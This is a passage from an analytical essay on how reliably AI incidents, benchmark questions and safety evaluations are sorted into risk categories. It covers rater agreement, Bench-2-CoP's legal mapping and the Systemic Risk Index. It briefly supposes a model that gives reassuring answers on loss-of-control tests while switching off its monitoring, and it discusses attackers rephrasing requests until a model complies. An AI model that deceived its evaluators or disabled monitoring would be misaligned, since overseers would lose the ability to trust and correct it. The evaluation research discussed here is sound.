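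Raters also need to agree on what counts as one item before they can calculate how often they put it in the same category. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) asks when a single AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The same question arises with tests such as LAB-Bench, which one rater might list as a single evaluation and another as four.

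### Does a language model agree with experts?

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the reports in the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*, which explains the severity scale, claims, citing a forthcoming article, that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other.

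The closest published test is a pilot study described in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified 10 incidents, using the same instructions as the model. They rated each incident's severity for 10 types of harm, which gave 100 severity ratings, and classified its cause, its type of risk and its risk level under the EU's AI Act. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus labels, and the team compared eight language models against those labels.

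The reviewers agreed only modestly with each other, with a weighted kappa of 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level. The prevalence of one rating may have lowered the severity kappa. Most incidents probably cause only a few of the ten types of harm, and if most ratings were "Negligible", a few disagreements about the rest would be enough to produce a low kappa. Either way, a model can agree with the reviewers on severity as well as they agree with each other and still be a poor guide to it.

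With the original instructions, several models equalled or beat the reviewers' agreement on severity, cause and broad type of risk, but on the EU risk level, four of the eight models had a negative weighted kappa. The team asked one of the eight, Claude Opus 4.6, to read all the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. With the revised instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five classifications. But the team had tuned the instructions on the same 10 incidents it used for the final comparison, so the result may not carry over to new ones. The team plans a larger study that will test the instructions on incidents not used to tune them.

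The comparison also favors the model, because the team compared the model with the consensus but the reviewers with each other. Suppose two reviewers give the same label to 6 of 10 incidents and settle the other 4 by adopting each reviewer's label for two of them. Each reviewer then matches the consensus on 8 of 10. A model that matches it on 7 beats the human figure of 6, although it matches the consensus less often than either reviewer. A fairer test would compare the model with each reviewer separately, or compare a third expert with the consensus.

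Ten incidents are too few to separate good classifiers from mediocre ones. If a model matched the consensus on 7 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true agreement rate would run from about 40% to 89%. The MIT AI Risk Repository treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. The pilot also covered only the original ten types of harm on the severity scale, which now has 13. The new ones are psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

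*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), an earlier account of the tool, estimated from spot-checks that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. On the tracker's current five-level scale, two points is half the distance from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". The differences were more common in categories that depend on interpreting a report's wording than in those with quantities to count. Mylius also found that commentary in the original reports contributed to misclassification, so the tool rated severity from a structured list of harms without the commentary. Commentary in a developer's report or a news story may also influence a person who uses it to sort evaluation results.

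The evidence supports using the tracker to find incidents and look for broad patterns, though the team says those patterns need further checking. It doesn't show that the tracker can reliably pick out the few catastrophic cases.

### One coder for each risk

The tracker takes its risk categories from the AI Risk Repository, a database that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026, *The AI risk repository*) compiled from 74 existing lists of AI risks. They extracted 1,725 risks and assigned 1,506 of them to a scheme of seven domains and 24 subdomains. Each risk was coded by one of three people, who discussed it with the team where necessary, so there were no duplicate codes from which to calculate a kappa.

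The article's high agreement figures concern selecting texts for the review, not sorting risks into categories. Two authors agreed on 21 of 23 records (91%) when they practised deciding which articles were relevant, and two people later agreed on all of the 10% of full texts they both checked. A reader who saw these figures without their context could easily mistake them for evidence that the risk categories are reliable. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that duplicate coding would reduce the risk of bias or error, and that they haven't tested whether independent users can sort new risks consistently.

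In Slattery and colleagues' scheme, the subdomains that would have to hold safety-evaluation results overlap. One covers cyberattacks, weapon development and mass harm. Another covers AI with dangerous capabilities, including weapons development, cyber-offence and self-proliferation. A test in which a model helps design a pathogen fits both. A test in which a model copies itself fits the dangerous-capabilities subdomain and a third, on AI that pursues its own goals. Slattery and colleagues accept that many risks span several domains, and they put each in the single most relevant one. This keeps the database simple, but a second coder could reasonably choose a different one.

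Wide categories make agreement easier. In the same scheme, biological weapons and cyberattacks share a subdomain, so one rater thinking of a biological virus and another thinking of malware would give the same label. Merging categories can never lower raw agreement, because every existing match remains a match and some disagreements become matches. A project that reports better agreement after switching from 24 categories to seven may simply be collecting less information from its raters.

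Labels from a single coder can also end up in other people's research. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used the repository's manual labels to compare the risks developers mention with the harms reported in the news. If a coder had put a group of risks in the wrong subdomain, the comparison would have contained the same error.

### How severe is a software flaw?

Security specialists have a much more detailed procedure for rating severity than AI evaluators do. Under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a rater answers eight questions about a software flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. A formula converts the answers to a score from 0 to 10, which falls into a severity band from None to Critical. CVSS comes with a specification, a user guide and worked examples.

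In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 196 users of CVSS, a system for scoring the severity of software security flaws, each rate four flaws from a set of eight. Raters showed almost no agreement on some questions, including whether a flaw in one component affects resources beyond that component's security scope. For each of the five flaws examined on this question, about 60% of raters gave one answer and 40% the other.

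Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, mixed in with two new ones. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of them gave a different severity to at least one of the two repeated flaws. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed severity band. These figures are consistent, because if each rating independently had a 43% chance of changing, about 68% of people would change at least one of two (1 − 0.57²). Treating the 68% as the share of ratings that changed would overstate the inconsistency by more than half.

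The raters moved 27 ratings to a higher band and 24 to a lower one, so they hadn't simply become stricter. Some scores may have moved only from 6.9 to 7.0, which crosses the line from Medium to High. But raters given the same description again chose a different band 43% of the time, so two different people are unlikely to be much more consistent.

These figures probably overstate how inconsistent CVSS is in general, because Wunder and colleagues chose common flaws and questions on which experts expected disagreement. In an earlier study they cite, which used an older version of CVSS and mostly randomly chosen flaws, 38% of the ratings differed in severity from those in the US national vulnerability database. Companies also rarely rely on one person's rating. Participants reported that ten evaluators were usually involved in an assessment, and more than half said that co-workers often or always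 reviewed their scores.

Neither years of working with CVSS nor attending official training courses measurably affected how many answers were correct, though few participants had taken the courses. People who consulted the documentation while rating did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. One participant admitted to choosing an arbitrary answer to force the score down to Low, so using a formula didn't make that rating objective.

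The study also shows how an agreement statistic depends on the assumed distance between labels. On one flaw, about 60% of raters answered "Network" and nearly 30% "Adjacent". On another, about 60% answered "Local" and 40% "Network". The agreement coefficient was 0.75 for the first and 0.21 for the second, even though the splits look similar. The coefficient treats the answers as evenly spaced points on a scale, where "Adjacent" is one step from "Network" and "Local" is two. A weighted kappa for AI risk levels requires a similar assumption about whether High is as far from Critical as from Medium.

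### Agreeing on the wrong category

Raters can also agree on a wrong answer. Wunder and colleagues asked participants what the CVSS question about "availability" refers to. According to the documentation, it concerns whether the affected component still works, not whether its data is available. Of the 196 participants, 74 chose that answer, while 112 chose one that also included the data. If two randomly chosen participants agreed, they would be wrong about 70% of the time. A majority vote would also have picked the wrong answer.

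Shared training can create this kind of agreement where none existed. If a codebook had the rule "file every test that mentions a pathogen under CBRN capability", trained raters would apply it easily and might reach a kappa of 1. But they would also file a test of whether a model refuses questions about pathogens under capability, even though that test measures safeguards. Agreement between raters using the same rule is evidence that they followed it, but it can't establish construct validity, which depends on whether the rule puts tests in the right categories.

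In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer at Meta classified 20 incidents without seeing the author's labels and matched all 20, for a kappa of 1.00. The engineer had also flagged four of the incidents as structurally ambiguous. The paper presents the match as strong evidence that its six categories are unambiguous, but two people can agree on ambiguous cases because they share a convention, such as classifying by cause rather than consequence. In two of the flagged incidents, a model had invented legal advice or citations, so the cause was hallucination and the consequence was legal liability. Under that convention, someone who later counted incidents of legal liability would miss both. With only 20 incidents, perfect agreement is also compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 83%, or a kappa of about 0.79.

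Language models can share mistakes even more easily. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* describes running a model three times on each incident and keeping the categories that appeared at least twice. This removes some random variation, but a model that consistently misunderstands a category will make the same mistake in all three runs. The MIT team's measure of self-consistency, 94% for Opus 4.6, has the same limitation.

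Using different models is better, provided their errors differ. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests a security organisation's list of the main risks of language models. Three models voted on how to classify 6,639 incidents, and the paper uses their agreement as a sign of confidence. If each model were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. If they all made the same errors, every vote would be unanimous, but the majority would still be right only 80% of the time.

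Raters still need a codebook, because without one they may use the same word for different things, which would make their labels of little use. A project should also try its categories on people who had no part in writing them, as Slattery and colleagues recommend for theirs. It can include some items with a known answer, such as a refusal test that raters should place under safeguards.

### The missing study

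No published study appears to report a kappa for independent raters sorting developers' evaluation results into common risk categories. Researchers have published agreement figures for related tasks, including the mapping of test questions onto legal categories in Bench-2-CoP and the scoring behind the Systemic Risk Index. The paired judgements by Reed and colleagues concerned only the quality of developers' reporting.

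The incident and CVSS studies are therefore indirect evidence. Evaluation results could be easier to sort than incidents, because a developer usually states which risk a test is for. But raters who copy the developer's heading will agree with each other even when the test measures something else. Severity is likely to be harder to rate than in CVSS, because raters have no common formula for AI risks and few past catastrophes to compare with.

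A useful study would give raters the tests and their conditions with the developers' headings removed. The raters would label category and severity separately, and the sample would include enough severe results to measure agreement on them. The researchers should publish each rater's labels for each result, so that readers can calculate whichever measure of agreement they prefer and see whether the raters agreed on the dangerous results or only on the harmless ones.

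## Mapping test questions onto legal risk categories

Developers publish only a few dozen dangerous-capability evaluations, but the benchmarks they use contain hundreds of thousands of questions. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 of those questions under the EU Code's four risks in *Bench-2-CoP*. In their final table, the questions "cover" harmful manipulation at 88.2% and each of the other three risks at 2% or less. They also published the counts behind these percentages, so readers can recalculate them and see where each comes from.

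### From questions to risks

The questions come from six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 115,700 | Academic and professional exam questions in 57 subjects |
| BBQ | 58,492 | Short stories that test for social stereotypes |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | Everyday reasoning |
| Big Bench Hard | 6,511 | Tasks that language models have found difficult |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Very hard questions written by experts |
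| TruthfulQA | 790 | Questions that invite false answers |

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each question with its answer and listed which of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities the question tested. A label applied if the question tested that capability or propensity directly, if a correct answer required it, or if the question's main concern related to it. One question could get several labels or none.

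The labels follow the Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk. The European Commission's final text lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities. The version in *Bench-2-CoP* leaves out capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights, and it treats misalignment with human intent and with human values as one item.

The Code doesn't map these sources to its four risks, so a team of experts did. They worked out how each risk might come about and assigned labels to it accordingly. Prandi and colleagues then added up each risk's labels and divided by the number of questions.

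| Risk | Published total | Largest contributor | Labels closest to the risk itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 (88.2%) | Hallucination: 104,640 | Manipulation, persuasion or deception: 642 (0.3%) |
| CBRN | 3,396 (1.7%) | Tendency to use capabilities harmfully: 1,857 | CBRN capabilities: 17 (0.01%) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 (0.8%) | Lawlessness: 1,353 | Offensive cyber capabilities: 31 (0.02%) |
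| Loss of control | 844 (0.4%) | Misalignment: 813 | Evading oversight, self-replication and automated AI research: 0 |

The last column is a recount with a much narrower rule. It reverses the order of CBRN and cyber offence and reduces the figure for harmful manipulation by a factor of more than 250.

### Why manipulation reaches 88%

Almost all of the manipulation total comes from two labels, hallucination and discriminatory bias (56,249). Most of the hallucination labels are on questions from MMLU, where wrong answers to factual questions were treated as hallucinations, so a wrong answer to a history question counts as evidence about harmful manipulation. Another 9,502 labels are for processing multiple modalities, such as images and sound, which the experts included because of deepfakes. But Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that most of those questions only describe something visual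 in words, so a geometry problem that describes a diagram could also count towards manipulation.

The Code's definition of harmful manipulation centres on the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A model can invent a date or assume that the nurse in a story is a woman without doing any of that. The mapping still has some basis, because a manipulator may need convincing falsehoods, stereotypes could help with targeting, and the Code's definition mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics.

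Bias questions may have ended up under harmful manipulation because no other category fit them better. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) observes that the four risks hardly refer to fundamental rights, except to a limited extent under harmful manipulation. Anyone who has to put a discrimination test under one of the four will probably choose manipulation. A fifth category for "none of these" would have kept most of the bias questions out of the total.

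The table's totals also add together questions about different components of a risk, so a question about any one component counts as much as a question about the whole risk. According to the experts, knowledge of CBRN weapons becomes dangerous when a model also tends to use its capabilities destructively and disregards the law. If a risk requires all of its components, the number of questions about its least-tested component is a better guide to how well the benchmarks cover it. That number would be 17 for CBRN and zero for loss of control.

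### Counting the same thing twice

The same 1,353 lawlessness labels count towards both cyber offence and CBRN. They make up 85% of the 1,595 cyber labels and 40% of the 3,396 CBRN labels. The 813 misalignment labels likewise count towards both harmful manipulation and loss of control.

A test can bear on two risks. If a model readily helps with crimes, that matters for both hacking and weapons, and filing the result under only one would hide its relevance to the other. Double counting becomes a problem when a reader treats the totals as separate bodies of evidence. If the lawlessness labels turned out to be wrong, two of the four totals would shrink, but the table doesn't show that those two depend on the same questions.

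The table's percentages also divide labels by questions, which can count a question more than once. BBQ has 58,492 questions, but its manipulation labels in the detailed breakdown add up to 59,818, so some questions must have been counted repeatedly. The breakdown implies that between about 80% and 89% of distinct questions must have at least one manipulation label. The repeated counting therefore has little effect on the headline figure, and nearly all of the inflation comes from the mapping.

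Overlap between risks is harder to see when it comes from different labels. In Humanity's Last Exam, 1,852 of the 2,500 questions have the hallucination label, which counts towards manipulation, and 1,852 have the label for harmful use of capabilities, which counts towards CBRN. These add up to 3,704, so at least 1,204 questions must have both labels and count towards both risks.

A sorter can handle overlap in several ways. Allowing each item only one heading, as Slattery and colleagues do, prevents double counting but hides real connections. A sorter can also split the weight, so that a question relevant to two risks counts as half for each. The simplest option is to leave the question under both headings and publish how many questions the two headings share.

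### Ethics exams as evidence of misalignment

Loss of control has 844 labels, and 813 of them are for misalignment. Prandi and colleagues found that the questions behind these 813 labels mostly test knowledge of ethical theories and come from philosophy exams in MMLU. They have weak construct validity for misalignment, which is a propensity, because a model could explain Kant's views on lying and still deceive its developer. Without the misalignment labels, loss of control would have 31: 15 for power-seeking, 11 for self-reasoning and 5 for autonomy.

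The CBRN total has a similar weakness. In the detailed breakdown, every label for harmful use of capabilities comes from Humanity's Last Exam, and these labels make up more than half of the CBRN total. (The breakdown has 1,852 of them and the overall table has 1,857, one of several small differences between the two.) Prandi and colleagues say this exam is the only one of the six that tests the propensity meaningfully, but the one question from it that they work through is a puzzle about pushing a boulder across a grid. It is hard to see how three-quarters of the questions on a very difficult exam could show whether a model tends to do harm.

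In that exam, the label counts are suspiciously similar, with 1,852 each for hallucination and harmful use and 1,855 for unreliability. The labelling model may have attached all three as a standard set for hard questions, without judging each separately. Even if the labels were right, they wouldn't belong mainly under CBRN, since the Code's example of harmful use is "to manipulate or deceive".

These labels also distort a second measure in the study, which weights the six benchmarks equally so that the largest don't dominate. Harmful use accounts for about 1% of all questions but 12.35% on this measure. The higher figure comes from one small benchmark, where 74% of questions have this label and which counts for a sixth of the average. Prandi and colleagues interpret the figure as a sign that the few benchmarks that test for this propensity give it high priority. It could equally be the result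 of a labelling error in that one benchmark, magnified by equal weighting.

### What the kappas cover

To check the labelling model, five researchers labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. Cohen's kappa between the model and the researchers was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, which Prandi and colleagues describe as "substantial" and "almost perfect" agreement. Both figures pool many labels and mostly reflect agreement on the common ones.

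The model classified 17 questions in the whole collection as testing CBRN capabilities, or about one in 11,500. At that rate, a sample of 597 would contain 0.05 of them on average, so about 19 samples in 20 would contain none. The expected number of offensive cyber questions is about 0.1, compared with roughly 340 for hallucination and 155 for bias. The kappa of 0.82 therefore reflects agreement on the most common types of question, and the kappas would be almost the same if the model could not recognize CBRN questions at all.

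Even the capability figure depends largely on one label, multiple modalities, which Prandi and colleagues themselves consider highly misleading because the questions are really text. At the model's labelling rates, the sample should contain about 47 capability labels, about 34 of them for multiple modalities. If the researchers applied this label as the model did, much of the agreement was on the wrong category.

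The sample can still put a rough limit on how many questions the model missed. If the researchers found no CBRN questions among the 597, the true share could still be as high as about 0.5% (with 95% confidence), or nearly 1,000 questions in the full collection. So the check can't confirm that there are exactly 17 CBRN questions, or that there are none on self-replication and evading oversight, but it would make a large number of missed questions unlikely.

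At least two researchers labelled 20% of the sample independently, but Prandi and colleagues don't publish how often they agreed, which makes the kappas harder to interpret. A kappa of 0.75 would be impressive if experts reached 0.70 with each other, but less so if they reached 0.95.

More importantly, the kappas measure agreement only on the first step, labeling the questions. The 88.2% depends mainly on the second step, matching labels to risks, which has no agreement figure. Another team could easily have matched them differently. For example, the experts assigned long-horizon planning to none of the four risks, although a model that escaped human control would presumably need to plan. Adding the 851 planning labels to loss of control would roughly double that risk's total, from 844 to 1,695.

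### What remains

None of this changes the main conclusion that general-purpose benchmarks contain very few questions that bear directly on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The shortage looks worse in the narrow recount. A developer couldn't use high MMLU scores as evidence that it had assessed these risks.

The zeros for self-replication and evading oversight cover only the six benchmarks Prandi and colleagues chose, so other tests for these risks may exist. They chose benchmarks that large developers commonly report, plus Humanity's Last Exam, and left out coding tests. Their survey of developers' documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used tests from SecureBio, the organisation behind the virology test, but the six benchmarks don't include those tests. AISI also has its own biology questions and 11 tests related to self-replication. Those 11 tests are far more informative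 about replication than another 100,000 exam questions would be, which is a reason not to measure coverage by counting questions.

Prandi and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They accept that language models make classification errors and are sensitive to the wording of instructions, that six benchmarks don't cover the whole field, and that their crosswalk is an interpretation. They expect their counts to overstate meaningful coverage because they credited benchmarks with indirect connections. They also know that developers commission specialised tests from groups such as METR and Apollo Research, but argue that these often confidential tests aren't part of standardised public accountability. That is a fair complaint about what outsiders can compare, but it doesn't support their stronger suggestion that developers are "flying blind".

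*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), for example, still sorts existing safety benchmarks under the same four headings.

### Would finer categories help?

With only four headings, many test questions fit poorly, so an obvious remedy is to add more headings. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) sets out a much finer scheme, based on a line-by-line reading of eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China and 16 company policies. It has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. Discrimination, which had to go under manipulation in *Bench-2-CoP*, has its own branch with 60 categories.

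Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) built *AIR-Bench 2024* on this scheme, with 5,694 prompts that each ask a model to do something risky. The score is the share of prompts the model refuses, so it measures propensity and safeguards rather than capability. The researchers wrote each prompt for a particular category, so nobody had to sort the prompts afterwards.

The finest level can reveal differences that an average hides. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, refused 70% of requests to make automated decisions about people. It refused more than 90% of those about social scoring, profiling and insurance, but fewer than 20% of those about housing and employment. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every network intrusion request but only half of those for spear phishing (fraudulent messages aimed at a particular person), a difference that a single cyber score would have hidden.

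The price is a small sample in each category. If N prompts are spread evenly over k categories, and the model refuses a share p of them, the standard error of the refusal rate in one category is

√(p(1 − p)k / N)

Splitting the same number of prompts into 314 categories instead of 45 makes the error about 2.6 times as large. The table applies this to the 5,694 prompts, assuming a model refused half the prompts in a category.

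| Categories | Prompts in each, if spread evenly | 95% interval for an observed 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,424 | 47% to 53% |
| 16 | 356 | 45% to 55% |
| 45 | 127 | 41% to 59% |
| 314 | 18 | 27% to 73% |

The last interval is still too narrow. Zeng and colleagues wrote only 5 to 10 basic prompts for each category and produced the rest by rephrasing them in an uncommon dialect or with an appeal to authority. A model that refuses the original will often refuse the variations, so these 18 prompts provide less information than 18 unrelated ones would.

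With so many categories, some will also look alarming by chance. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests of every kind. With 18 independent prompts in each of 314 categories, about nine categories would still show a refusal rate of 72% or lower, and a reader could mistake them for real weaknesses. The gap between insurance and housing is too large to be explained this way, but a gap of 15 or 20 points in one category could easily be noise.

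Raters also have more chances to disagree. The scheme divides harassment into 11 categories, including bullying, threats, intimidation, shaming and humiliation. Two people could agree that a message is harassment but disagree about whether it is bullying or intimidation. When Zeng and colleagues mapped three other benchmarks onto the scheme, they stopped at the 45-category level because overly fine categories "might hinder accurate mapping".

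The kappa of 0.86 between a language model and human graders measures agreement only on scoring responses, so it doesn't show whether people can apply the finest level of categories consistently. The sample had 78 prompts, which left at least 236 of the 314 categories unchecked. A study of agreement on the categories would need about 9,400 items to have 30 in each, while four categories would need only 120.

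A large number of categories can also give a false impression of breadth. The creators generated 132 of the 314 categories by crossing one list with another, 72 for privacy and 60 for discrimination. If a rater weighted all 314 equally, these two subjects would make up 42% of the score, whatever their importance. The scheme also covers company policies on what users may do with a model and deliberately leaves out policies on what a model can do, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A self-replication test therefore has no obvious place in the scheme, so the 314 categories can fit a result less well than the EU's four do.

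A project that stores each result under a fine label can merge the labels later for a summary, but splitting a coarse label requires going back to the tests. Fine divisions are most useful where the harms or the safeguards differ, as they do between biological and nuclear risks. Separating those results would also make it possible to compare developers whose thresholds cover different parts of CBRN. The differences between bullying and intimidation are probably too small to justify dividing harassment results this way, at least for someone deciding whether a model is safe to release.

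## Ratings that combine many tests into one score per category

Prandi and colleagues counted test questions but didn't score any models on them. Other projects score models and combine the results into one rating for each risk category. The Systemic Risk Index gives letter grades, Concordia AI publishes risk indices, and Shanghai AI Laboratory places models in green, yellow and red zones. A model can do well on one of these ratings and badly on another, even if neither contains a mistake, because the three projects measure different things.

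### How the Systemic Risk Index works

EuroSafeAI, a group that includes several of the index's creators, released the Systemic Risk Index in September 2026. It covers 18 models from nine developers and uses the EU Code's four categories. Jacob Emmerson and colleagues explain the method in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, linked each benchmark to particular harms using the MIT AI Risk Repository, and linked each harm to one of the four risks. They used only the benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence. They accept that other experts might choose differently, and give no agreement figure for this step.

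Each model gets every item in several forms. The original wording is left out of the score because the model may have seen it in training. Four rewrites count towards it: a paraphrase, a switch between formal and casual language, a reframing (such as asking for a list of steps), and a follow-up that asks the model to reconsider its answer. Another language model also puts the request into an invented workplace scenario, with supporting documents and some pressure to complete the task. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. On all five scored CBRN and cyber tests, a model earns a high score mainly by declining to help, so the index measures propensity and safeguards rather than capability.

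The score then becomes one of 15 grades from F- to A+. The published grades fit equal bands of 6⅔ points, which puts the line between B and B+ at 73.33, so Anthropic's cyber score of 73.27 is a B. Equal bands are easy to understand, but no boundary corresponds to a particular level of danger. A B in cyber therefore does not indicate whether a model is below a developer's threshold.

The table gives each developer's worst-case scores, which the index calculates from a model's weakest response to each item. The last column is a recalculation in which every scored test counts equally.

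| Developer | CBRN | Cyber | Loss of control | Manipulation | Published total | Total with equal weight for each test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85.7 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 59.8 | 73.5 (B+) | 66.2 |
| OpenAI | 82.4 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 67.5 (B) | 61.3 |
| xAI | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | 59.6 (C+) | 50.6 |
| Z.ai | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 59.3 (C+) | 53.1 |
| Google | 60.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 37.4 | 50.9 (C) | 43.7 |
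| Alibaba | 53.6 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 39.1 | 48.3 (C) | 43.2 |
| Meta | 37.5 | 34.3 | 32.5 | 31.3 | 33.9 (D+) | 32.6 |
| DeepSeek | 29.2 | 23.5 | 38.8 | 35.0 | 31.6 (D) | 32.5 |
| Mistral | 9.4 | 10.2 | 25.2 | 26.7 | 17.9 (F+) | 21.7 |

The published total gives each category a quarter of the weight, however many tests it contains. Manipulation has 11 scored tests, cyber has three, CBRN has two and loss of control has one, so the single loss-of-control test counts as much as all 11 manipulation tests together. Weighting each test equally would move Z.ai above xAI and almost erase Meta's lead over DeepSeek, but the rest of the order would stay the same. Neither weighting reflects severity. For example, a ten-point fall in either CBRN or manipulation lowers a developer's published total by 2.5 points.

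### What the category scores contain

Google's CBRN grade is a B-, which does not describe its models' results on either of the two tests behind it. The models almost always passed HarmBench, scoring 97.2, but did badly on SOSBench, scoring 24.6. A response fails on HarmBench if it walks someone through a chemical or biological attack, and on SOSBench if it leaves the person more capable than general knowledge would.

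The only loss-of-control test is a set of multiple-choice questions about the model's attitude toward gaining power or resources, its own survival, and joining other AI systems against their human operators. The answers are stated preferences, so a model could give all the reassuring ones and still switch off its monitoring during a long task, or choose answers that favor its own survival and never act on them.

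Many of the manipulation tests don't measure manipulation. Three come reasonably close: SocialHarmBench contains requests for harmful political content, PersuSafety contains requests to persuade people for an unethical purpose, and DarkBench checks for flattery and other ways of steering a user. Others measure how the model rates political leaders, whom it chooses as role models, or whether it agrees with statements from a mid-century personality scale for authoritarianism. A model could have authoritarian leanings without trying to manipulate anyone. Two more tests use similar human-rights scenarios, based on rights from different legal documents, so the category score partly counts the same thing twice. If only the three closest tests counted, Meta would score 39.1 and DeepSeek 34.6, reversing their published order.

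### A "worst case" that is still an average

Dashboard users can switch between two ways of combining responses. The average gives half the weight to the four rewrites and half to the scenario. The worst-case score takes the model's lowest score on each item across those five forms, then averages these minimums over all items. Switching to the worst case lowers every model's score by between 14.8 points (Claude Sonnet 5) and 36.6 points (Llama 3.1 8B).

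Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.7 Flash have almost the same average score, at 72.4 and 72.3, but their worst-case scores are 35.8 and 49.3. Llama must therefore handle many items well in some forms and badly in at least one other. The worst-case score is the better guide to misuse because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until something works.

"Worst case" here means the wording on which a model scores lowest, not the most harmful outcome, and the index does not weight failures by severity. A model that gets full marks on 99 of 100 items but gives working instructions for a pathogen in one form of the last item would have a worst-case score of 99, an A+. A model whose only failure was to write a piece of mild propaganda would get the same score.

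The worst-case score also depends on the number of forms. If a model has an independent 90% chance of responding safely to each form, its average is 90, but its worst-case score is about 59 with five forms (0.9⁵) and about 35 with ten. Worst-case scores from projects that use different numbers of forms are therefore not comparable. Grading errors also lower the worst-case score more than the average. A grader that wrongly fails 3% of safe responses would take 3 points off a perfect model's average and, with five forms, about 14 off its worst-case score.

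### How well the scoring holds up

Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade the responses that need judgement. Emmerson and colleagues compared their grades with those of two people who graded a sample without seeing the models' grades. The table gives Cohen's kappa, with the number of responses in brackets.

| Category | Between the two people | GPT-5.6 Luna and people | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and people |
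|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 0.84 (15) | 0.84 (15) | 1.00 (5) |
| Cyber offence | 0.78 (25) | 0.89 (25) | 0.84 (25) |
| Loss of control | 1.00 (5) | 1.00 (5) | 1.00 (4) |
| Harmful manipulation | 0.79 (50) | 0.66 (50) | 0.71 (49) |
| All | 0.82 (95) | 0.78 (95) | 0.79 (83) |

The overall figures are good enough to support using language models to grade responses at this scale. The perfect kappas are much weaker evidence than they look, because agreement on five responses out of five is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused to grade 12 of the sampled responses, 10 of them about CBRN. If it refused the most harmful ones, its perfect CBRN figure covers only the easier cases.

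The graders may also favour responses written in a style like their own. They are language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models lead the ranking. The published kappas are broken down by risk, not by developer, so readers can't use them to check for this bias.

The rewrites need checking as well, because a rewritten request may no longer test the same harm. One person compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and judged that 80 (83%) still tested the same harm. Among the manipulation items, only half of the paraphrases and changes of register did. Three of the eight CBRN scenarios also failed the check. That is a small sample, but scenarios make up half of the average score, so even a modest failure rate could distort it.

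The published example of a scenario has a related flaw. The instructions required the scenario-writing model to leave out rules of conduct, so that the tested model would have to supply its own. But the resulting system prompt describes an AI that works without ethical constraints. A model that complies may be following that line, which wasn't in the original request. In the worst-case view, one form with this kind of added pressure can determine the whole item's score.

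Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard and rate 13 statements about it from 1 to 5. Twenty gave a 4 or 5 for understanding what the score represents, but only 12 did for being able to tell a missing measurement from poor performance, and only 10 for understanding what the score does not represent. People often overestimate how well they understand something, so fewer might have shown this understanding on a quiz.

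### Adding capability changes the order

A model that agrees to everything but can do very little is less dangerous than its safety score suggests. The dashboard therefore lets users bring in capability with the formula

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score and c is the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of general ability tests. The user chooses the weight w, from 0 (only safety counts) to 1 (only capability counts, and lower capability is better). The result is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the two parts instead of adding them.

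In an invented example, a strong model has s = 80 and c = 58, and a weak model has s = 60 and c = 10.

| Weight w | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 |
| 0.27 | 67 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 73 |
| 1 | 42 | 90 |

The scores are equal when (80/60)^(1−w) = (90/42)^w, so w is about 0.27. The strong model looks safer below that weight, and the weak model looks safer above it. The right w depends on how much the user worries about what a model could do if its safeguards failed, so no experiment could find it. The slider is useful because it makes this choice visible.

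The choice of c is harder to defend, because general ability isn't the same as dangerous ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics may know little virology. The dashboard displays results from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons, but only as a diagnostic that doesn't affect the grade. The Intelligence Index also goes through numbered versions. If a new version had harder tests, every model's c would fall, and some models could change rank even though the models themselves hadn't changed.

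### Concordia AI's risk indices

Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, includes capability in its risk ratings. The first report from its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers in four domains: cyber offence, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. In each domain, a model gets a capability score for what it can do and a safety score for how well it refuses harmful requests or behaves, and the risk index combines the two.

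A simplified version of such an index would be
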